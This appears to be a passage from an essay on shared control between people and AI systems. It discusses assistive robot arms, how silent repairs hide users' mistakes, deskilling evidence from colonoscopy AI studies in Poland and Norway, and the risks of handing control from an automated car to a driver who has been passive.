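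The change between the tasks is more convincing. Before the second task, uninjured people reduced the help on average, although their performance got worse. People with spinal cord injuries increased it and became faster. The study doesn't report how many of the seven slow rounds came from injured users, and it included only four of them, so it can't show whether they gave up speed for control as often as the others did. Someone who will use the arm at every meal may also want different things than a volunteer who uses it for an hour.

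People who accept help give up some of their sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that this feeling weakened as task performance improved when people grasped objects with an assistive arm. Javdani and colleagues compared two kinds of assistance in 2015, and the users who leaned towards the slower one also felt more in control with it.

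People also seem to judge a machine's failures more harshly than their own. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people tended to prefer steering a robot arm themselves to leaving it fully autonomous, although they did worse by every objective measure when they steered. Nineteen failed at least once while steering, but only two commented on their performance. A robot may therefore have to be much more reliable than its user before the user is willing to give it full control.

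Newer results limit how widely this applies. When Zhou and colleagues asked 13 people to rank four ways of controlling a real robot arm, without knowing which was which, nobody ranked unassisted control first. Six chose takeover, in which touching the joystick gave them full control, four chose equal blending, and three chose blending weighted by agreement. In simulation, agreement-weighted blending got seven of the 14 first-place rankings and takeover got six.

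The benefit of help was much larger here, since takeover more than doubled the success rate and also reduced workload. Gopinath and colleagues mention an earlier study of robot arms in which users tolerated losing control only in return for a significant improvement. People may also object more to having to fight the help than to the help itself. In the takeover version, the model steered for more than half of the time but never resisted the person. McMahan and colleagues' copilot overrode pilots only when doing so suited every goal, and those pilots felt about as autonomous as when flying alone. Hanabi players preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one that scored about the same. Researchers therefore can't predict from a team's score which partner people will want to keep using.

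### Repairs that hide the mistake

People learn from the results of their actions, and a silent repair changes the results they see. Suppose someone is learning to pick up glasses with a robot arm and tries two grips. Without help, one works 90% of the time and the other 96%. If the robot silently corrects four out of five failures, the person sees the first grip succeed 98% of the time and the second 99.2%.

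The difference between the grips' drop rates has shrunk from six percentage points to 1.2, so the person now needs about five times as many attempts to tell which grip is better. Someone who settles on the worse grip will drop one glass in 50 while the robot is helping and one in ten when it stops. If the robot signaled each rescue, for example with a short vibration, the person could count rescues as failures and learn as quickly as before, without breaking the glasses.

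Adapting can also deprive people of practice. In the chess example from the first section, the engine plays the quiet move B because its partner rarely finds the follow-up to the sharp move A. A partner who never faces positions like A has little chance to improve, but an engine that optimizes only the current game would never play A just to give its partner practice. Under a fair coin, playing A instead of B lowers the pair's expected score by 0.0875 points each time. If practice raised the partner's success rate from 30% to 80%, A would be better than B by the same amount. If ten practice plays of A were enough to produce that improvement, the pair would recover the lost points over the next ten choices of this kind.

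Professional Go players learn from AI in a way that avoids both problems. Since AlphaGo, they have used strong programs to review their games and have adopted moves that teachers used to discourage, such as invading a corner very early. They see their mistakes after the game, then play the next one alone. A partner that repairs mistakes during the game takes away some of the experience that players would learn from in a review.

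### When the help stops

The most widely discussed evidence on whether AI assistance makes people worse at their work comes from colonoscopy. The doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), while an AI draws boxes on the screen around anything suspicious. The AI only advises, so this is not alternating control, but the studies measure how doctors perform without the AI after they have had its help.

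Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, doctors had AI help on some dates and not others. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

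The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) and lists several reasons for caution. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups differed. It is also unclear whether all the later cases without AI were chosen at random. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change. The computer scientist Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

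However, the later group contained more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this difference should have raised the detection rate. When the researchers adjusted for it, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that is quicker to record because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

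| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. They still found somewhat more after it was removed, but by then the doctors with the highest detection rates were doing a larger share of the colonoscopies. This remaining increase disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Pedersen and colleagues had expected a lasting benefit, but there was no clear sign that months of using the AI had taught the doctors to find more polyps unaided.

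The trial doesn't rule out moderate changes. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two for the experienced doctors, and from a fall of about five to a rise of about seven for the less experienced ones. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies also measured different situations. In Norway, the AI had been permanently removed by the last phase. In Poland, the doctors were still using it for other patients, so they alternated between assisted and unassisted work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to alternating control, where the AI's help keeps returning. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI, since they found no more polyps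 with it than without it.

The AI could harm unassisted work by changing where doctors look. In an eye-tracking study that both groups cite, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box may search less actively when the AI is off.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that randomized trials may overstate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. These trials have found that AI raises adenoma detection, from 36.7% to 44.7% in a pooled analysis of 44 of them, while many observational studies have found no benefit. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI, 30% with it, and 22% without it afterwards. A trial that began after the doctor had got used to AI would measure a benefit of eight percentage points, when the real improvement was two. Zhou considers this explanation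 hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had used AI before.

In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparent loss of skill may be "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The Polish figures don't show whether the doctors improved at anything else.

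In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating. Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. With one positive and one negative study, skill loss within a few months is possible but far from certain.

### Taking over after a passive spell

A person can keep all their skill and still be unready to use it when the AI hands over control. When an automated car sounds an alarm, a driver who was looking at a phone can usually get their hands on the wheel within a few seconds, but they take longer to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing and to steer smoothly. In the pair Go game in Wuzhen, a top professional who had watched every move still used up his hour of thinking time trying to continue from AlphaGo's moves.

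A partner model should therefore depend on how long the person has been passive, as well as their skill. Suppose an automated car will reach complicated roadworks in a minute. The chance of a serious error there is 1% for an alert driver, 4% for the car and 10% for a driver who has just taken over. On the empty road before the roadworks, the chance is 0.1% for the car and 0.5% for a driver who has just taken over. These figures are illustrative.

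| When the driver takes over | Error on the empty road | Error at the roadworks | Total, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute before the roadworks | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| At the roadworks | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Not at all | 0.1% | 4% | 4% |

An alert driver handles roadworks better than the car does, so a switching rule that compared the two would favor the driver there. But if the handoff came only at the roadworks, the result would be the worst of the three options. The driver does better only if the handoff comes early, while mistakes are still unlikely to matter.

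When the AI can't see the difficulty coming, it may still be able to make the situation easier before it hands over, for example by slowing down and leaving a large gap to the car ahead. If that cut the unready driver's risk at the roadworks from 10% to 3%, handing over would again be better than letting the car continue. This is the same choice as playing the quiet move B in chess, except that even an expert driver may need the easier situation for the first few seconds after taking over.

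Even a driver who has time to get ready for each handoff can lose skill over months from lack of practice. In Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' simulation, the switching program gave the human control mainly in heavy traffic, where the human was better, and the simulated human never got out of practice. A real driver would lose the easy driving that keeps their skills up, and could lose that advantage. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened airline pilots' manual flying. If lack of practice raised the driver's risk at the roadworks from 1% to 5%, even an early handoff would be worse than leaving the car in control.
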